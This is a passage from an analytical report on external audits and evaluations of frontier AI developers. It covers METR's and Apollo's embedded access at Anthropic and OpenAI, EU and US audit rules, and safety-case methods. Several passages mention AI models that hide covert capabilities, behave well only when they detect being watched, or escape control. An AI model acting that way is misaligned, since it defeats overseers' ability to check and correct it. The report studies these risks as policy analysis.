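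METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7-fold acceleration Anthropic had reported in the safety document for a recent model, because METR's included newer, unreleased models. The difference between the two figures is small compared with METR's confidence interval, but Mowshowitz notes that with the public models alone, a sceptic could still argue that there was a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to maintain. Mowshowitz also says that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is some reason to think they did not just find what they were looking for.

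METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one and with other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This comparison was closer to an audit than the rest of the project, because METR checked a developer's published claims against evidence that only insiders had.

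Readers cannot do the same with METR's claims. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose the redactions and whether a finding depended on them, and did. It accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

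That argument has merit, because if faster progress is dangerous, publishing instructions for it could make AI less safe. But it only justifies keeping the evidence from the public, not limiting it to Anthropic and METR. Mowshowitz passes on a suggestion that the United States Congress should subpoena the full report, and a second evaluator under the same duty of secrecy could also check the analysis. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who described the project as her colleagues' work, thinks their findings already put Anthropic past the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic said it would publish its own assessment of where it stood. If the two disagree, readers will need the evidence that Anthropic removed to judge who is right.

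### Six people and a list of approved contacts

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He adds that evaluators with an employee's access will have as much to read as an employee, and may spend most of their time keeping up.

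METR's six-person team at Anthropic has 12,000 working hours a year, at 2,000 hours each. Reading the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack would have taken about 65,000 hours, so the whole team could cover less than a fifth of the records from that one incident in a year. Apollo's six people have about 4,000 hours in four months, or 1,000 for each of its claims, including the time needed to write both reports.

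A small team can still answer a well-chosen question. In 11 weeks of work on AI-assisted research, METR could produce an estimate for the whole company because the company had already gathered most of the data and METR did not need to read everything. It is much harder for a small team to show that nothing bad has happened anywhere in the records. Krell proposes that the number of embedded evaluators should grow with the capability of the models, which seems reasonable, although the companies would have to find the people.

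Talking to employees can save a small team a lot of time, because employees who know where the problems are can point them out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's Slack messages, where employees discuss their work.

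Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

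The confirmation rule has some justification because an employee may be mistaken or speak loosely in casual conversation, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. The rule about approved contacts is harder to defend, even though OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. The employee with the most important information may be one who disagrees with a manager, and that person would have to let the company know about the conversation before having it.

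On 14 October, METR published a proposal asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish on time, and be open about redactions and limits on access. METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced the next day, meets much of the last request. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows it to explain the effect of redactions but falls well short of allowing private interviews. The documents Apollo receives may also be incomplete, since OpenAI can restrict its access for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, according to *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, an article on the Russian technology site The Geek.

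### Payment and choice

More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on 18 September about what makes an embedded evaluator independent. The letter says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture the same day and said it would pay for the work directly, but that in the long run the money should come from a shared pool or from governments.

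Direct payment does not break the letter's last condition, as long as the fee stays the same whatever Accenture finds. Companies pay their financial auditors too. The rule about other business is harder to satisfy, because Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI and so has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the companies that make it. Anthropic presents this experience as an advantage, because Accenture knows how large organisations use AI. The work could be both an advantage and a conflict of interest, and the test of Accenture's independence will be whether it ever publishes something that costs Anthropic money.

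METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It does not seem to have deferred much to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that one of the company's risk assessments did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it reported that another understated how fast research was accelerating. But an evaluator can depend on a company for access as well as for money, and METR admits in the Frontier Risk Report that it left out some unflattering claims.

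Among OpenAI's assessors, Goodfire looks least like an auditor. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. The work may be very useful, but it is better understood as help for OpenAI's safety team than as a check on it. Mowshowitz also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Apollo Research says it bars people with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in evaluating it.

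The companies choose their evaluators, and rules about money don't change that. A developer that dislikes an assessment can pick someone else next time, and the evaluator knows this. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations. Oversight is already concentrated to some extent, because METR has places at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

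### The companies' reasons for caution

METR's double role also helps explain why the companies worry. An evaluator who has seen one developer's training methods could unintentionally pass them on to a competitor. Escorts and company laptops protect against theft, but evaluators will still remember what they learned. The information most useful for judging a risk is often what a rival would most like to have, and a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and the companies told Reuters that this leads to disputes and redactions.

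Embedding can also be the safer way to share secrets, because a company that lets an evaluator work in its own office does not have to send its most sensitive files anywhere else. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that embedding allows deeper access under stronger security controls.

OpenAI also told NPR in its defence that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. This is narrowly true, but the company had related guidance to draw on. METR (2025) lists a published standard, AEF-1, on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, points to existing advice on reporting results. The GovAI paper, published eight weeks before OpenAI's announcement, recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and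 a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Anthropic's terms with METR had been public for a month when OpenAI made its announcement.

OpenAI also describes its programme as a first phase and expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Access to training data and internal code goes well beyond that. Terms have improved before. METR could not disclose redactions after its summer pilot at OpenAI, but by October it could publicly dispute them at Anthropic. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

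Critics have some reason to doubt that OpenAI will follow. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the November agreements offer less. Three former safety employees, whom OpenAI had fired, said they feared the company was retreating from the promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". He may be right about the motive, but OpenAI may also have promised too much in a hurry and then discovered how complicated the promise was to keep. That second explanation will be hard to believe if the next round of agreements still excludes private interviews and internal messages.

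### Where this falls on the scale of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four grades of audit, which they call AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, with limited access, and depend heavily on what the company tells them. Most outside testing before 2026 resembled this. At level 2, auditors examine the company as a whole, see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

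Levels 3 and 4 move towards continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Level 4 should be strong enough to support an international treaty, where each side needs to know that the other has not hidden a forbidden project.

The Frontier Risk Report falls between levels 1 and 2. METR looked at how whole companies used their agents and saw a lot of private information, but it studied one threat for one month. OpenAI's autumn agreements also fall between the two levels, because they give deeper access than level 1 usually involves but each assignment is too narrow for level 2. Somebody would have to combine the four assignments to get a view of the whole company, and none of the four assessors has that job.

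METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to level 2. It covers risks, incidents and company practices, and METR can compare what the company publishes with what its staff see. But the arrangement is new, and whether it reaches level 2 will depend on what METR manages to examine with six people. Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that continuous oversight of a company would cost several million dollars a year. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend at least $400 million a year on average, although this covers much more than audits of Anthropic.

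None of these arrangements reaches level 3, because none solves the completeness problem. The outsiders still rely on the company's honesty about what exists. They could check this by adding up the computing power used by every training run the company discloses and comparing the total with what its data centres used, since a large hidden run would leave a gap. During its autumn investigation, METR saw figures for training compute in many areas of Anthropic's work. To use them for this check, METR would also need records of the total from someone other than Anthropic, such as the companies that supply Anthropic's computers.

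## The European Code of Practice and audit laws: what rules require when qualified evaluators are scarce

Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators access voluntarily and chose which ones. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have started to require outside assessment, so a company may have a duty to use a qualified evaluator when none is available.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) addresses the shortage of qualified evaluators. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models carry "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Code is a voluntary way to meet those duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. The Act requires all such companies to evaluate their models, but the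 duty to use outside evaluators comes from the Code, so a company that hasn't signed could try to comply another way. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### When a provider needs outsiders, and when it does not

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. The company's own staff evaluate the model for each risk. Independent external evaluators must do so too, with two exceptions.

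One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. It applies only if the provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and knows of no difference in its design or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't matter to the risk. A version of the medical chatbot's model with a gentler manner and no new scientific ability might qualify. A more capable flagship model usually would not. The comparison can be weak because outsiders may never have evaluated the earlier model. Any model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the earlier one if the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

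The other exception applies when a provider looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must have started early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) fairly summarises this as a case where evaluators "cannot be secured after reasonable efforts", but leaves out what the provider must do next. The provider must still run its own evaluations, and when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable, it must take into account the extra uncertainty of having no outside check.

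Suppose a company scores its model's ability to help with a biological weapon from 0 to 100, treats 80 as unacceptable, and normally keeps a margin of 10 points. A model that scores 65 passes. Without outside evaluators, the company might widen the margin to 20 points. The model would then fail, and the company would have to add safeguards and reassess the risk before release. If the company widened the margin to only 12 points, the model would still pass. The Code gives no figure for the adjustment, so the outcome depends largely on whether the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, questions the company's choice.

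That seems a reasonable compromise. A flat ban on release would let a handful of busy evaluators delay any model, while a plain exemption would reward companies for failing to find an evaluator. The search is the weak point, because a company could publish a call with a tight deadline and unattractive terms, then truthfully report that nobody suitable had accepted. Signatories must explain to the AI Office why they used no outside evaluator, so the Office can at least ask to see the terms.

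The shortage exception applies only before release. After release, all signatories, including those that found no evaluators beforehand, must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' chains of thought where these exist. Only similarly safe models are exempt. Providers can't normally hold up the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, and they can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. These evaluations come too late to inform the release decision, but they give new evaluators a way to gain experience.

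### What makes an evaluator qualified

An external evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, technical experience in evaluating models, and proper information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it sees. A university laboratory that knows a great deal about viruses could still fail to qualify because its information security is inadequate.

The Code gives examples of suitable backgrounds for members of an evaluation team, including a doctorate or equivalent research experience relevant to the risk, three years' work in a directly relevant field, or having designed an evaluation method that others have reviewed or widely use. Few people have three years' experience in a new field, so in such fields the Code also accepts equivalent study or work in a neighbouring field. These qualifications don't show whether a person is good at finding dangerous behaviour,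 and benchmark audits found errors by physicians and mathematicians who were also highly qualified.

The provider must supply enough access, information, computing power and time. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators report their results, but the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### High-risk systems: self-assessment, and a postponement

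The AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, whatever the size of the model. They include sorting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and classifying emergency calls. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider assesses itself, without an outside examination. It checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark.

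An outside body must take part in assessing an AI system in two main situations. The first is when the system is biometric, such as face recognition, unless the provider has fully applied official European technical standards, in which case it may assess the system itself. The second is when the AI is in a product that already needs outside certification under European safety law, as many medical devices do. These outside assessors are called notified bodies because a national authority checks their competence and independence and then notifies the Commission.

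The Copenhagen cardiac arrest tool poses the same dangers however it is classified, but its classification could determine who must assess it. As software that helps to classify emergency calls, it would probably fall under self-assessment. The panel that examined it thought it was very likely a medical device, in which case it would probably need assessment by a notified body.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but an amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European standards were late, and many national governments were late in naming the authorities that designate notified bodies. Without the standards, a provider assessing itself had no agreed criteria, and a biometric company had to use an outside body, which might not yet exist. The Union therefore postponed the duties for high-risk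 systems, whereas the Code lets a company go ahead and treat the lack of an evaluator as a source of uncertainty.

### Illinois creates the demand, California regulates the sellers

In the summer of 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The state Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. It covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

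Under the Senate's text, a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. If a developer promised to test whether every model could help with biological weapons, the auditor would check that it ran the tests and acted on the results, but the developer could still pass if the tests were poor.

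The Senate's text is less clear about how sure the auditor must be. Accountants distinguish between reasonable assurance, where they gather enough evidence to state that the accounts are fair, and limited assurance, where they state only that they noticed nothing wrong. The text refers to generally accepted auditing standards without choosing between the two, and it doesn't define "substantially". The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. An accountancy firm could meet that requirement by hiring the right people. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the premises without taking notes.

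Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Two California laws signed that September regulate the people who offer audits but don't make audits mandatory. From 2029, under the bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone selling an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join a public register. An auditor can't assess its own earlier work or assign anyone who held a responsible position in the audited area of the same company in the previous 12 months.

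Auditors register by submitting a description of themselves, any certifications they hold and an account of their methods, without sitting an examination. The team on each audit must collectively have the necessary skills, but the auditor judges this itself, and licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules count as meeting the requirement. More usefully, the report must list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access, so a reader could tell whether an auditor found no problems or examined very little.

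The other Californian law, SB 813, provides for state recognition of "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The state must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. Under the text published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one of these organizations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit carried out to a recognised standard, but the audit doesn't decide the case. The version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in July also counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as audits, but the final law defines an audit only by the controls needed to comply with state law.

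| | Who may assess | What they examine | What they must conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators with expertise in the risk, technical skill and good security | The model, for each systemic risk | Nothing fixed; the provider judges whether the risk is acceptable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider; a notified body for some biometric systems and regulated products | The system, its documents and the provider's quality management | That the system meets the Act's requirements |
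| Illinois, from 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | Whether the developer has "substantially complied" |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Registered auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | No set level of confidence; the report must state its limits |
| California SB 813, voluntary | Organisations that the state recognises | The risks of an AI system or model | Depends on standards still to come |

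Only the Code requires outside testing of frontier models for dangerous abilities, and qualified people are hardest to find for this work.

### How short the supply is

A rough calculation suggests that the work would require a modest number of people. If a team of five spends 20 business days on each of the four risks, evaluating one model takes 3,200 hours. Twenty such models a year would take 64,000 hours, the work of 32 full-time people. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute alone had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

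However, companies tend to release models at about the same time, and five releases in one month would occupy 100 evaluators at once. Twenty days is also enough only if a suitable test exists. METR might need 9,000 hours just to time people on longer tasks, which is nearly three times the whole estimate for one model. Evaluators also have different expertise, so a malware expert can't fill a gap in a team that studies biological viruses.

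The independent groups are small for the work they have taken on, as the six-person teams at Anthropic and OpenAI show. METR has struggled to hire despite new funds, which suggests that money alone will not quickly produce more evaluators. Developers and regulators compete for the same people, and developers can usually pay them more. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said that the AI Office needed many more highly qualified staff.

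Some weapons work also requires a security clearance. In the United States, details of nuclear weapon design are classified even if a private person works them out. Evaluators and developers' staff who lack clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is correct. Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, to test its models. The Code allows "proxy evaluations for classified materials", in which testers use open material that calls for similar skills. More people can do these evaluations, but someone with clearance still has to judge whether the proxy resembles the classified material.

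The European Union has already passed a law that needed more assessors than existed. In 2017 it tightened its rules on medical devices and made all the assessors, called notified bodies, qualify again. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications under the new rules, and the notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. The following year the Union extended the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 because it feared that hospitals would lose devices they relied on. AI evaluators have much less experience to build on than the notified bodies, which had worked with medical devices for decades.

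### Boilers, accounts and paperwork

Supporters of mandatory audits reply that professions grow when the law creates work for them. At a hearing on an early version of AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argued that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal. Supporters also often cite boilers. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state passed a boiler safety law two years later, and by 1915 American mechanical engineers had published a national code.

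There are signs of something similar in AI. BABL AI, an auditing firm that supported the Californian register and might profit from it, points to an international association of algorithmic auditors that its chief executive helped to found. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start in Illinois leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. A firm is much more likely to train auditors if it knows that the law will require companies to hire them.

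At the same hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without them would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The Chamber represents businesses that would pay for audits, but its concern is serious. New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools offers some support for it. Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found published audits from only 18. That isn't clear evidence of a shortage of auditors, because the law leaves employers a lot of room to decide that it doesn't apply to them.

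The historical examples are weaker support than the supporters suppose. Insurers began inspecting American boilers in the 1860s, and New York began licensing public accountants in 1896, nearly four decades before federal law required audits of companies that sold shares to the public. In both cases the law expanded a trade that already had a working method. A boiler inspector could fill a boiler with water, raise the pressure above normal and look for leaks. Nobody has an equally decisive test for whether a model would help someone make a weapon or deceive its developer.

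Mandates will therefore probably work better for compliance audits than for evaluations of systemic risk. Checking whether a company kept its promises is close to what auditors already do, and Illinois may well have competent auditors for this within a few years. Evaluating a model for systemic risk depends on methods that are still in dispute. Legal demand may speed up research on them, but it can't guarantee that the research succeeds. The danger is that compliance auditing grows quickly, looks reassuring and draws attention away from evaluating systemic risk.

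The first Illinois audits will provide some evidence, but a run of favourable reports would fit either view, because the developers might have complied. A more informative test would be to have two auditors examine the same developer separately and compare their conclusions, or to plant known gaps in records and count how many each auditor finds. Regulators could also check whether serious incidents happen at companies that just passed an audit, and whether the audit covered the control that failed. If mandates are creating a profession, auditors should increasingly find faults that the companies missed, and companies should change their practices as a result.

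In Europe, use of the shortage exception could help measure the supply of evaluators. The AI Office receives an explanation each time a signatory releases a model without outside evaluators, so it could publish how often that happens and for which risks. If such releases become rarer and evaluation standards don't drop, the legal demand is producing evaluators. If companies keep reporting that they searched and found nobody, more legal demand is unlikely to help until someone pays to train evaluators.

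## Safety cases: a reviewed argument in place of an exhaustive review

Under the European Code, a company that finds no qualified evaluator must still decide whether its model is safe enough to release. It can make that decision easier to check by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers look for steps in the argument that might be wrong and ask how the conclusion would change if they were, instead of repeating every test.

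*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Railways and aviation also use safety cases. In these industries, engineers start the safety case while designing the system, revise it when something changes, and close it only when they take the system out of service.

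### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation, which the Copenhagen panel had also planned to use. The claims at the top of a safety case are too broad to test directly, so the case breaks them down into claims narrow enough to be supported by a test result, a formal proof, a company record or an expert's opinion.

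Arguments connect the levels, usually in one of two ways. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For instance, the claim that the medical chatbot handles chest pain safely might become one claim about people having a heart attack and another about people with a strained muscle. Substitution replaces something hard to observe, such as the chatbot's advice to real patients, with something easier to observe, such as its advice in 200 written cases. Decomposition must be justified by a further claim that the parts cover the whole, and substitution by a further claim that the written cases resemble real patients.

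A defeater is a reason a step might be false or unsupported. For example, one defeater for the substitution is that real patients describe their pain less clearly than the written cases do. Safety case writers record each defeater next to the step it threatens, then answer it, change the system, or leave it as a doubt that the decision-maker can see.

### From the top claim to one test score

Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber ability. Its top-level claim is that the whole system poses no unacceptable risk. They don't support this claim, and include it only to show that the cyber argument is one branch of a larger one, alongside branches for weapons and loss of control. Someone would have to argue that these branches cover every major danger and that several acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues expect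 developers to rely on outside assessors, including governments, for this.

The cyber branch starts with the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then splits into conventional and novel attacks. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the developer must show that it will watch for them after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and respond effectively. As is usual with monitoring after release, the first attack may do its damage before anyone notices.

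For conventional attacks, the developer claims that the model would not make attackers more capable, even without safeguards. It supports this claim with risk models, each naming an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a person with no technical training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. Developers choose the easiest such scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with these won't help with harder ones. But tasks that are hard for people aren't always hard for models, as GPT-5's uneven results in METR's tests showed.

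The developer next turns the scenario into test tasks. One kind is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model may attempt the tasks alone or with human oversight, or the developer may compare how people perform with and without the model's help.

The lowest level of the argument is a piece of evidence, such as the finding that the model scored no higher than cybersecurity apprentices on tasks about discovering vulnerabilities. Suppose apprentices solved 12 of 40 tasks and the model solved 7. Anyone can check those numbers, but it is much harder to check the steps from them to the claim that the model won't help an amateur attack a power station. The claim holds only if the tasks resemble real attacks, the testers drew out the model's full ability, and the list of scenarios includes the easiest dangerous one.

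Experts have to judge all of this. Goemans and colleagues based their risk models on earlier research and advice from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. A developer can support its choice of tasks with expert opinion or an experiment on human performance. The template also assumes that someone else has decided how much risk is acceptable, given the system's benefits. Goemans and colleagues don't set a numerical limit because they think tying test scores to one would suggest more rigour than anyone can yet achieve.

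They call the template a proof of concept, and in 2024 they thought a full safety case for a frontier model was not yet feasible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a similar sketch and warns that such a case might be neither sufficient nor sound. Both use an inability argument, which works only while models are too weak to do harm. Once tests show that a model could do harm, its developer needs a control argument (the safeguards would stop it) or a trustworthiness argument (it won't do harm even though it could). Both are harder to support, because safeguards can fail and a model may behave well only when it detects signs of being watched.

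### How experts put a number on a claim

A reader who accepts the argument's structure may still want to know how likely its conclusion is to be true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this for a small part of the cyber template. They used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, which checks the argument's logic first and then assigns probabilities to its parts.

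The probabilities have to come from someone's judgement. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, collects such judgements without letting the most senior or loudest person dominate. Experts give anonymous estimates with reasons, a coordinator circulates a summary, and everyone may revise. Suppose three experts put the probability that the model can't find serious vulnerabilities at 95, 90 and 60 per cent. The third explains that several of the model's attempts ended because the test software crashed. The other two hadn't noticed this, and they lower their estimates to 75 and 70 per cent.

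Barrett and colleagues used language models in place of human experts. Other people can rerun the procedure and read all the reasoning, which they usually can't do with a private meeting of human experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily accurate. Language models learn from much of the same text, so several may make the same mistake and produce similar estimates. Barrett and colleagues recommend only that the approach be investigated further.

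They also distinguish confidence in a claim from any probability stated in the claim. A company might claim that its chatbot never gives dangerous advice about chest pain, or that it does so less than once in 10,000 answers. The company can be more confident of the second claim because it is weaker. A safety case with a very high confidence figure may therefore have a top claim too weak to be much use to a patient.

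### Ten claims at 95 per cent

Suppose the top claim is true only if ten other claims are all true, and the reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent, so that the truth of one says nothing about the others, the probability that all ten are true is

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60.

Reviewers rarely know that claims are independent; five of the ten might rely on the same set of tests, for example. If each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false and the reviewers don't know how the claims depend on one another, they can say only that the probability of all ten being true is between 50 and 95 per cent. It is 95 per cent if the claims can only be false together, and 50 per cent if no two can be false together.

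In general, if the claims have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, the probability that all are true is at most the smallest of them. It is at least 1 minus the sum of the doubts, where the doubt about each claim is 1 − *p*. If the doubts add up to more than 1, the lower limit is zero. These limits are called Fréchet bounds.

| Claims and confidence in each | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
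|---|---|---|---|
| 7 claims at 95% | 70% | 65% | 95% |
| 10 claims at 95% | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| 20 claims at 95% | 36% | 0% | 95% |
| 10 claims at 99.5% | 95% | 95% | 99.5% |

Barrett and colleagues found that each of the seven components in their small part of the cyber argument needed 99.3 per cent confidence to reach 95 per cent overall. They doubt that anyone could justify such confidence, especially for predictions about the future. Past errors in expert checking give some reason to agree. Epoch AI first thought that 7 per cent of its vetted mathematics problems had fatal faults, but eventually had to correct or remove 42 per cent.

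The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because a safety case may have separate lines of support for the same claim. If two independent lines each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1 per cent. But if both depend on the same test, that chance could be as high as 10 per cent.

No adjustment of this kind helps with a claim that the writers left out. Suppose the safety case for the chatbot has ten claims about the model's medical knowledge, but none about whether patients give it the information it needs. If that missing claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the rest, the probability that all eleven are true is about 42 per cent, while the figure calculated from the written safety case would still be 60 per cent. This omission is realistic, since the models in Bean and colleagues' study did far better alone than when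 people used them.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are very hard to get and that much of the benefit comes from trying to get them. An expert who has to choose between 80 and 95 per cent must explain the 15-point difference. Standards for aircraft software and car electronics prescribe how much work a given level of danger requires, but frontier AI has no equivalent, so each developer has to decide how much work is enough.

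### The Nimrod safety case

The most serious objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. A developer that has spent heavily on a model will look for evidence that supports releasing it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who also worked on the experiment with 27 versions of one program, warned in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to look for ways in which it could be unsafe.

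On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot air duct. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the company had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct was among them.

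Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case became paperwork to confirm this. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter and easier to understand. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on what could go wrong.

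Supporters of safety cases for AI would answer Leveson by having someone else look for faults. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers from outside the company attack the argument, much as red-teamers attack a system. The reviewers would search for defeaters and rank them by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the conclusion and how much work it would take to settle. A doubt that two days of work could resolve might come before a slightly more likely one that needs six months. The developer would also have to update the safety case when the system or the evidence changes. QinetiQ's role on the Nimrod shows that appointing an independent reviewer isn't enough.

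### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period to 15 July. Its section on misalignment reads much like a safety case and is organised around eight claims. The first is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned, and whether safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if they were.

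Anthropic gives four lines of support for its claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes deliberately designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. It rates none of the four as supporting more than "unlikely" by itself. Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't share a weakness. Another of the eight claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which at least gives reviewers a specific claim to dispute if they think Anthropic has left something out.

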